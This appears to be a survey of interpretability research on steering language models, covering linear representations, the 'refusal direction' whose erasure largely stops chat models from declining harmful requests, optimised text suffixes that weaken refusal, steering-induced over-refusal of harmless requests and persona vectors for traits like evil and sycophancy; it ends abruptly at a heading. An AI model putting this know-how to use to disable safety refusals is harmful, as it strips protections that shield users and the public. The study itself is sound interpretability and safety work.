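# Steering facts and steering behaviour in large language models: refusal directions, stored knowledge and linear representations of belief

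## Activations, directions and steering

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. As it processes the text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read and overwrite these numbers while it runs. Overwriting them to change what the model writes is called steering. Steering requires no retraining, and making the same edit for every prompt is enough to change some behaviours. For example, such an edit can make a chat model decline requests or stop declining them. Attempts to change what a model knows in the same way have been much less successful.

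### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, each vector has 4,096 entries. Every layer then reads from and adds to the vector at each token position, and this running vector is called the residual stream.

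A layer makes two additions. Its attention component collects information from the current position and the earlier ones, and it is the only part of the model that moves anything between positions. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right) then works on each position separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as two sums. With hᵢ for the residual stream at position i, and leaving out details such as normalisation:

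h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (at the next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the vector at the final position with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. So for the model to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the vector at "in" must have a large dot product with the vector for "Rome". Researchers can use a technique called the logit lens to apply this last step to the residual stream of a middle layer and see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there.

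Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that stream. An experimenter can steer the model by adding a vector in the same way, and the change carries forward into everything the model computes afterwards.

### Finding, adding and erasing a direction

A direction is a unit vector r̂ in the space of activations. The dot product r̂·h is a single number, the component of an activation h along r̂. For some properties of a text, this number tracks the property fairly well.

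Sentiment is a harmless example. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote short film reviews from a template, half with positive adjectives and half with negative ones, and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. The simplest way to get a direction from such data is to subtract the mean activation for the negative reviews from the mean for the positive reviews. This difference in means is a vector r, and dividing r by its length gives r̂.

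In the first layer of the small model GPT-2, the difference in means pointed in nearly the same direction as a trained linear probe, which is a linear classifier that reads a property from activations. Their cosine similarity was 0.991, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and random directions scored about 0.005. The component along a sentiment direction also reflects the meaning of a phrase, as well as the mood of single words. In "You never fail", the component at "fail" starts negative and turns positive a few layers later.

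With a direction in hand, there are two basic edits. Steering adds a multiple of the vector:

h′ = h + αr

Erasing subtracts whatever component the activation already has:

h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂

If a residual stream had only two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the component of h along r̂ would be 3. Adding 2r̂ would give (5, 4), and erasing r̂ would give (0, 4). Neither operation changes the second coordinate. The same addition would move an activation of (−7, 4) to (−5, 4), preserving the difference between the two activations. Erasing r̂ would send both to (0, 4), and later layers could not recover the difference. In a real model, r̂ will not line up with a coordinate axis, but the arithmetic is the same.

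Adding a direction and erasing one also differ in where they happen. Arditi and colleagues add the raw difference in means at a single layer, at every token position, which shifts each activation by the distance between the two averages. They erase a direction at every layer, because any later layer could otherwise write the component back in.

Tigges and colleagues had a model continue a review that began with someone who had loved a film, and steered it by adding negative multiples of the sentiment direction to its activations. Larger multiples made the continuations steadily more hostile, though they stayed mostly coherent. The researchers were wary of this method because large additions can push activations to values that never occur in normal use, and the model's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it ordinarily works.

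### What an edit can prove

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour on a prompt where the behaviour would not otherwise appear. Erasing it tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why with two toy circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the first, component C fires if either A or B does. Switching on A is then enough to trigger C, but switching off A alone does not stop C, because B still triggers it. In the second, C fires only if both A and B do, so switching off A stops C, but switching on A alone does not trigger it.

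Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. Some attention heads stay inactive until an experimenter disables another head, and then take over much of its task. Heimersheim and Nanda mention one measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. So if erasing something has little effect, that is only weak evidence that it did not matter.

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, best addresses the worry about unnatural values. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", an experimenter runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one chosen activation with its saved counterpart, and checks how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any effect must come from it. For the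 same reason, the method misses components that treat both prompts alike, such as one that registers that the answer should be a city.

Patching by copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation (disabling a component) and with prompts not used in the original search, because a copied activation may not fit its new context.

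An experimenter can also patch along one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h + (r̂·h_source − r̂·h)r̂

If the source activation in the toy example is (1, 9), patching along r̂ turns (3, 4) into (1, 4). The new component is a value that the model produced on a real prompt without intervention. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction, or a small set of directions, along which this swap changes the output in the intended way. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering tests whether a direction has any causal effect, erasing tests whether the model depends on it, and distributed alignment search tests how few dimensions carry the effect.

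### Three meanings of "linearly represented"

The idea that models store concepts as directions is older than the transformer. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, trace the hypothesis to such findings and point out that people have since used its name for several different ideas. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers that had used the name by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

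Park and colleagues distinguish three readings of the claim that a model "linearly represents" a property. In the measurement reading, a linear probe can read the property from the activations. In the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes the property in the output and leaves unrelated properties alone. In the subspace reading, the differences within matched pairs, such as king and queen, all lie along one line. The strongest version of the subspace reading is that one dimension holds everything the model has about the property, so erasing that dimension would remove all of it.

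Park and colleagues prove that the three readings fit together if one measures angles and lengths with what they call a causal inner product. They also built a male-to-female vector from pairs of words and added increasing multiples of it to Llama-2-7B's representation of "Long live the". As the multiple grew, "queen" overtook "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually fell out of the top five.

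This proof covers only the vector just before the final prediction, and only directions that come from the model's own output vocabulary, so it does not justify moving freely between the readings. Lee and colleagues stress that most probing and steering happens in the middle layers, where the proof does not apply. A probe trained on examples there can also pick up the wrong feature. If the French texts in its training set were mostly about men, the direction it learns for "French" would partly represent "male".

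A direction that can be used to read a property from a model's activations may not be able to change that property. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes on 8,000 prompts to read people's birth years from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. They then tested each probe's direction by swapping the component along it between activations. For example, they gave the activation for someone born in the 1920s the component from someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the predicted decade moved. The ordinary least squares probe fitted its own data better than any other method they tried, but swapping along its direction left a squared error of 13.7 in the predicted decade, the same as with no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) fitted the data less well but cut the error to 7.1. Distributed alignment search, which optimises for the swap directly,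 reached 6.4.

The cause is a simple division. Along each principal direction of the data (the independent axes along which activations vary), a probe's weight is

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation and the target, var is the variance of the activations along that axis, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Least squares sets λ to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful axis has variance 4 and covariance 1, while a nearly silent axis has variance 0.0001 and, by sampling luck, covariance 0.0001. Least squares gives the useful axis a weight of 0.25 and the silent one a weight of 1. With λ/n = 1 the weights become 0.2 and about 0.0001, and the noise is gone.

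Testing the Llama probe on fresh data would have revealed the problem, since its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the least-squares probe did very well on fresh data and still had no causal effect. Good prediction, even on new examples, therefore doesn't guarantee that the network uses what the probe found. Ridge regression doesn't guarantee it either, because they tested only one large language model and the penalty worked because they chose its strength by the effect of the swap.

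A direction that changes the output may still hold only part of the property. Tigges and colleagues took real film reviews that Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, had classified correctly, and erased a sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while erasing random directions changed it by less than 1%, so the sentiment direction clearly mattered a lot. But guessing would have scored 50%, which means about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing remained, carried by something outside that direction.

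Some properties do not fit on a line. Days of the week repeat, so a natural way to arrange them is in a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of weekdays and months, and evidence that the models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for calendar arithmetic. The search used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. This lets researchers look for structure without naming a property in advance. The precise shape of the weekday representation is still unsettled, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines it. Lee and colleagues list other exceptions, including a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition.

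The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is in serious doubt. The weak version, that they represent some features this way, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues argue that it cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of the "some". They propose that any such claim should name the model, layer, property and data, and state whether it concerns what a probe can detect or what the model uses.

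The choice of property alone can determine how accurate a linear probe is. Researchers trained linear probes on a model that played the board game Othello to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, and got 62 to 75% accuracy. When they trained the probes to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

### From behaviour to facts

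In this field, a stored fact is an association between a subject, a relation and an object in the model's weights, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). A model might store this association and still classify a true sentence about the tower's location as false, lack a usable signal that the answer is stored, or refuse to give the answer.

Geography seems less promising for steering than it first looks. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B and found a shared direction for all but one of them (the step from a thing to its parts). One of these directions goes from a country to its capital, and the step from "France" to "Paris" is roughly parallel to the same step for other countries. Because the vector is the same for every country, it can represent the relation between a country and its capital, but the information that France's capital is Paris and Japan's is Tokyo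 has to come from somewhere else.

A single direction seems to be enough to control refusal in a chat model, even across requests that otherwise have little in common. Arditi and colleagues found one such direction in each of 13 open chat models. Adding it makes the model refuse, and erasing it largely stops the model from refusing. Why is there no comparable direction for the capital of France, one that would change that answer on any prompt without changing the answer for Japan?

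## The direction that controls refusal

Developers first train a base model to continue text, so it will often follow a question with another question. They then fine-tune it on conversations to make a chat model, which answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues proposed that these refusals depend on one direction. They studied 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. An earlier steering vector, built from multiple-choice questions, had changed refusals in multiple-choice tests but not in longer replies.

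### Choosing one vector

The search began with 128 harmful instructions from published safety tests and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. Chat software wraps every instruction in a template, fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so the tokens after the instruction are the same in every prompt. The activations at these tokens can still reflect what the user asked for, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens.

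Arditi and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean activation on harmful prompts at each of these template tokens in each layer. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidate vectors.

To choose between them, the researchers used another 32 instructions of each kind. Generating a full reply for every candidate would have been slow, so they looked only at the first token of the reply. Gemma's refusals usually begin "I cannot", for example, so the probability p of the token "I" is a good estimate of how likely Gemma is to refuse. They converted p into log-odds:

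refusal metric = log(p / (1 − p))

A metric value of zero means even odds of refusal. A candidate direction qualified only if adding it raised the average metric above zero on harmless prompts and erasing it barely changed the model's predictions on them. The researchers also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply stand for a word like "I". Of the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose erasure lowered the metric most on harmful prompts.

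The selected vectors came from layers between a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through each model, and in nine of the 13 models they came from the last template token. Their strength varied widely. Adding the selected vector to Gemma 7B raised the average metric on harmless prompts to 6.9, or odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of refusing. In Llama-3 70B, the average was 0.13, or odds of about 1.1 to 1.

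### The two tests

Because the researchers had picked each vector for its effect, they tested the vectors on new prompts. They first erased the direction while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud, privacy and disinformation. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and used another model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Refusals fell sharply in all the models. In Llama-3 8B, they fell from 95% of replies to 1%, and the share of replies classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

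Those last two figures differ because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. Erasing the refusal direction in Llama-3 70B stopped it from refusing a request for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, but the model still replied that the evidence shows the Earth is round.

For the second test, they added the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. The models refused requests they would normally have answered. Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, replying that yoga can be dangerous and that people should not attempt it without guidance. It also refused to list some present continuous verbs, saying this would be "illegal and unethical".

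The direction passes the tests for both necessity and sufficiency, but these tests don't establish what it means. The absurd excuses about yoga and verbs would make sense whether the vector meant "decline this" or "this is dangerous". Arditi and colleagues leave the question open and use "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a harmfulness vector from a refusal vector. They computed the first at the last token of the instruction, from harmful and harmless requests, and the second at the last template token, from refused and accepted requests. They then followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal.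 Adding the harmfulness vector tended to change this answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No". In the three models they tested, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the refusal vector therefore seems to act mainly on the response and much less on the model's judgement of whether the request is harmful.

### What else changes

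A vector that stopped refusals by wrecking the model would be of little interest, so Arditi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks with the direction erased. These are some of their scores, before and after:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
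| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

On benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most of the differences were within the noise. Qwen 7B, one of two exceptions, had a real loss in mathematics. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, where refusing to answer is similar to correcting the user. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama-3 8B normally rejects the premise, but with the direction erased it speculated about national security and public panic. A lower score may therefore mean that the model corrects people less often, rather than that it has lost any facts.

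Erasing the direction impaired text prediction less than subtracting the vector, although both stopped refusals about equally well. The researchers measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on replies each unedited model had written. For Llama-3 8B, the loss was 0.195 without an edit, 0.213 with the direction erased and 0.441 with the vector subtracted. In an invented example, the component along the refusal direction averages 5 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones. Erasing the direction sets both to 0. Subtracting the difference of 4 brings harmful prompts down to 1 but also pushes harmless ones to −3, a value the model may never produce on its own.

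These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warn that they may not hold for larger or proprietary ones. They also describe their selection procedure as a set of heuristics and the result as an existence proof.

### Why refusal is easy to steer

A chat model's refusals tend to look alike, while its other answers vary widely. For Gemma 2B, the probability of a single opening token was enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Refusing is close to a yes-or-no decision, and the component along a single direction is enough to represent one. This is a natural explanation for why refusal fits on one direction, but it is an interpretation, whereas the separation of prompts was measured.

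Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence about where the decision takes shape. They removed the template tokens that follow harmful instructions and counted how often the models still refused. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. They also examined cases where a model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. In these cases, the activations at the last token of the instruction mostly resembled those for other requests of the same type, harmful or harmless, while the activations at the last template token resembled those for other requests that had received the same response.

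Arditi and colleagues found part of the link between the two positions in Qwen 1.8B, where the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the last token normally attend to the user's instruction. This suggests that the model gathers information about the request and turns it into a refusal signal at tokens that every prompt shares. An experimenter can look for the signal in the same place each time, surrounded by the same text. But most refusals remained after the template tokens were removed, so the decision can't depend on those tokens alone.

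Fine-tuning probably helps too, because it trains the model to refuse otherwise unrelated requests, such as those involving fraud and harassment, in much the same words. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal directions for different categories of harm were more alike than the harmfulness directions for those categories. This fits the explanation, although nobody varied the training to test it. Fine-tuning may attach refusal to a signal that already exists in the base model. Base models don't refuse, but in four of them Arditi and colleagues found that activations on harmful prompts already pointed towards the refusal direction of the corresponding chat model, while activations on harmless prompts did not.

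A small push early in a reply can also affect everything after it, because a model generates each token based on the ones before it. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models trained with a marker at the start of each reply that labels it as a refusal or an ordinary answer. After training, the marker largely determined which kind of reply followed. This is direct evidence that an opening can determine how a reply continues, but these models had learned to associate the two, and even then the reply did not always match the marker. Arditi and colleagues also collected a reply in which Qwen 72B began with a refusal and then complied.

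The direction probably does more than promote a word like "sorry". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applies the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. "Sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, but it ranked first in all 17 refusals by layer 23. Most of the vectors that Arditi and colleagues selected came from earlier layers relative to model depth, though in other models. The result shows when the word is chosen, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* explicitly does not treat that as the moment of decision.

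The most general explanation, which applies to any behaviour, is that a difference in means is an average of many individual differences and represents them well only if they point in similar directions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 36 datasets, steering had larger and more consistent effects where the individual differences agreed with the average. In the six datasets hardest to steer, the differences were scattered, some at right angles to the steering vector. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), finds that this agreement correlates with every measure of steering success it uses.

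The length of the average vector is much less useful for predicting how well steering works. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between the size of the separation and the quality of steering across 50 behaviours. A toy example shows how both results can hold. Suppose two prompt pairs have activation differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), and another two have differences of (3, 9) and (3, −9). Both averages are (3, 0), so the vectors have the same length. But the cosine similarity between each difference and its average is 0.95 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so the second vector describes neither of its pairs well.

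Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama-2 7B, new prompts that the model refused had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, compared with −0.14 for prompts that it accepted. The direction therefore generalises to new prompts, as one would expect if the differences it is derived from largely agree.

### Behavioural switches and persona vectors

Refusal is a clear example of a behavioural switch, meaning a behaviour that one direction can strengthen or weaken across many unrelated prompts. The direction must also work on prompts that were not used to find it, and it must leave the model's output usable. Because this definition concerns only effects, a behaviour can qualify even if it is unclear what the direction represents or if other directions have the same effect.

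Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which apply the same subtraction to character traits. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and test it independently in *Steering at the Source*. For each trait, the experimenter writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. For the trait "evil", one prompt in a pair might ask for malice and the other for kindness. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of replies.

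Izawa and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 20 new questions, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A single vector could strengthen a trait under neutral instructions, or weaken it when the system prompt instructed the model to show it. Strengthening was harder because coherence fell sooner and more steeply. One of their measures averages the best trait scores available at each level of coherence from 80 upwards. When they added the vectors to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B after an MLP, this average was 14.3 for evil, 22.7 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 17.8 for humour. Adding them after the attention component instead raised the averages to 22.3, 40.1 and 29.6.

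These traits respond to a shared direction, but pushing them far enough to be obvious often damages the text. A refusal may be easier to produce without such damage because it is short and formulaic, whereas a joke has to suit its subject. The effect also depends on which part of the model is edited. In Qwen2.5-7B, Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in one layer that contributed strongly to all six of the traits they studied. Steering only those heads raised the figure for humour to 60.7. Disabling heads that contributed strongly, starting with these three, sharply reduced the traits even when prompts called for them, while coherence stayed stable.

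In their results, MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits (all except hallucination, the tendency to make up details), even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an edit is harmless. For refusal, the loss measurements are more reassuring than the MMLU scores in the table.

Like the refusal direction, persona vectors seem to predate fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted them from 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of the base model OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the timing depended on the trait. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished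 chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pretraining vectors. A vector can evidently control a trait without being the only direction that does, and the same may be true of refusal.

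## Whether refusal is one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal. Their result does not rule out that refusal also depends on other directions, or that another direction would work as well.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by training them instead of averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training rewarded a direction if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and erasing it made the model answer harmful ones. It also penalised a direction if erasing it changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

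In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, the trained directions had fewer side effects than the difference in means. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without an edit, 52.8 with the difference in means erased and 56.7 with the trained direction erased. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this benchmark may therefore have come from other information mixed into the difference in means, rather than from the loss of refusal.

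Wollschläger and colleagues then trained several directions together to form a cone. Given N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero.

For N = 2, this is a quarter of a plane with b₁ and b₂ as its edges. The definition excludes negative multiples because they would reduce refusal. During training, the researchers repeatedly sampled directions from inside the cone so that all of them, not only the edges, would control refusal.

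They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To measure how well a cone worked, they drew 256 directions from it, erased each in turn and checked how often the model answered harmful requests. The results got worse as cones gained dimensions, because more of the sampled directions had little effect. This happened faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models than in the larger ones.

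Two directions at right angles can each be both sufficient and necessary for the same behaviour. In an invented example, a model refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates is above 4. A harmful prompt has the activation (3, 3) and a harmless one has (0, 0). Erasing the first coordinate of the harmful prompt gives (0, 3), whose sum is only 3, so the model complies. Erasing the second coordinate has the same result. Adding 5 to either coordinate of the harmless prompt makes the model refuse. Every direction between the two axes also passes both tests, so the whole quarter-plane is a cone of refusal directions.

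But in this example, whether the model refuses depends on one number, the sum. Finding a cone shows that many directions can control refusal, but not that the model has many mechanisms for it. The example also suggests why larger cones work less well. If five coordinates contribute equally to the sum, erasing one removes only a fifth of it.

### Independent directions

Nor do right angles guarantee that two directions work separately. If r̂ and v̂ are at right angles, erasing v̂ leaves the component along r̂ as it was:

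r̂·(h − (v̂·h)v̂) = r̂·h

However, later layers take the edited activation as input, so they may write less along r̂ than they otherwise would. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and found that erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions r and v meet it if, at every layer l under study,

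cos(hˡ, r) = cos(hˡ with v erased, r) and cos(hˡ, v) = cos(hˡ with r erased, v)

Erasing one direction must not change how closely the activations align with the other, even after the effects have passed through the network.

The researchers added a penalty for breaking this condition and searched again, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference in means and of all the directions they had already found. Several directions still stopped refusals far more often than random ones did, although those found later tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing the directions together worked better with each one added, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the difference in means. Erasing several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. If the independent directions were all versions of one signal, erasing more than one should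 have made little difference.

This is good evidence that refusal has more than one cause inside the model, but it is hard to say how many. Wollschläger and colleagues measured independence only at the last token. They also trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The search might also find directions that the model never uses in practice. To check, they optimised strings of text to add to harmful requests so that the activations aligned less with one of the independent directions. The model then complied with 36% of the requests, about as many as when they erased that direction. This shows that text alone can move activations along the direction. But the optimisation also rewarded compliance directly, so that movement may not account for all of the 36%.

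### Refusing for different reasons

Chat models sometimes refuse requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a user asks for something the model cannot do or forgets to attach the document they want summarised. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that treat the model as a person, need abilities it lacks, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer. The remaining category comes from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals.

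For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosine similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise was small. In Gemma, the similarity between directions for different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, while the XSTest direction was almost at right angles to the one for incomplete requests. Safety and policy refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing abilities or information formed another.

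Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At high strength, each of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of benign ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses almost everything, so lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 60, the crime direction made Gemma refuse every benign request, while the direction for requests that treat it as a person made it refuse 66% of them. But at half that strength, the crime direction also made it refuse 66% of benign requests, and the two settings produced almost the same share of warranted refusals (98% and 100%). The directions differ in the strength they need, but the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is similar. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which barely changed either rate.

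The directions differ more in the reason the model gives for refusing. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, one direction made the model reply that an AI is not capable of stealing, and the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it did not understand. Joad and colleagues had another model classify the refusals. In Gemma, every refusal produced by the "treats it as a person" direction cited the model's limits, and every one produced by the professional advice direction cited safety. Llama's reasons were less consistent. With the "treats it as a person" direction, its most common reason was safety, at 48%.

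These differences might only reflect the topics of the prompts, so the researchers rewrote some prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction led Gemma to cite its abilities in 26 of 50 replies, up from 6. Turning safety prompts into incomplete requests had no such effect, and the other successful rewrites made only a small difference. The directions therefore seem to contain some information about the reason for refusing, separate from the topic, but the evidence is uneven.

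Erasing directions reveals more of a difference than adding them. Joad and colleagues erased a safety direction in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, then tested each model on prompts that Gemma had originally refused. Gemma no longer refused any of the prompts about crime or hate speech, but it still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% of the prompts in each of the other three non-safety categories. Llama and Qwen refused between about 30% and 50% in most of the non-safety categories, although the lowest rate was 11%. Llama and Qwen may not have refused all of these prompts originally, so their figures do not show how much their refusal rates fell.

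The safety direction accounts for more than half, but not all, of Gemma's non-safety refusals. Joad and colleagues explain this by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core of features. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations just before Gemma's reply into 16,384 possible features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features most strongly associated with refused prompts, compared with benign prompts the model had answered. At layer 20, 893 features were on all 11 lists. Other features appeared on only some lists and related to particular kinds of request, such as transcribing audio.

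The true core may be smaller than 893 features, because a list of 1,000 is long enough to include features that barely separate the two groups. Most categories also shared the same benign prompts, which makes the lists more alike. A steering test gives better evidence for a shared core. The researchers averaged the directions of the top ten features for each category, and adding this average raised both refusal and over-refusal. Ten random features had a much weaker effect.

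A shared core could produce all these results, as a toy example with three coordinates shows. The first coordinate is the core, the second represents "I can't do this" and the third represents "this is unsafe". The direction for refusals over missing abilities is (1, 1, 0), and the one for safety refusals is (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, and adding either raises the core by the same amount. Erasing the safety direction reduces a safety refusal to zero, but it changes a refusal over missing abilities to (0.5, 1, −0.5), in which the core keeps half its original value.

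Real directions transfer less predictably. On a mixed set of prompts that Gemma normally refuses, erasing the direction for any single category stopped at most 14% of refusals, while erasing directions built from a simple mixture of all the categories stopped 46% on average. The results also depended heavily on the choice of prompts, even within one category. Two directions built from small samples of the same safety dataset stopped 2% and 76% of refusals. When a direction fails to transfer, the cause may be a poor estimate of the shared part rather than a separate mechanism.

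### What zero means

Erasing a direction sets the component along it to zero, which makes sense as a way to remove refusal only if zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that there is no general reason to expect this. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant allows "no refusal" to lie at a value other than zero, just as an absence of heat does not lie at zero degrees Celsius.

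In an earlier invented example, the component along the refusal direction averaged 5 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, so zero was close to the harmless average. Now suppose the averages are 25 and 21. The difference in means is still 4, but erasing the direction shifts the activation on a typical harmless prompt by 21, over five times that difference, and may produce an activation the model cannot handle.

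Marshall and colleagues therefore replace the component with a baseline from real prompts. If m is the mean activation on harmless prompts and r is the difference in means, their edit is

h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂ + (r̂·m)r̂ + αr

In the example, every prompt gets a component of 21 when α is 0 and 25 when α is 1. Adding r without this correction would leave harmful and harmless prompts as far apart as before.

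"Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function" reports tests of the method on ten models. The clearest evidence that the edit needs a baseline came from a version of RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Erasing the refusal direction made it produce nonsense, whereas the affine edit with α = 0 produced coherent text. In Llama-3 8B, the affine edit made the response depend much more on α and less on the prompt than simple addition did.

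Even so, responses to harmful and harmless prompts differed, and Llama-3 8B came closest to uniform behaviour at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be flawed or that the edit may not fully erase the information. Later studies found other refusal directions, which could also explain the difference, since an edit along one direction leaves the others in place.

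### Judging harm and declining

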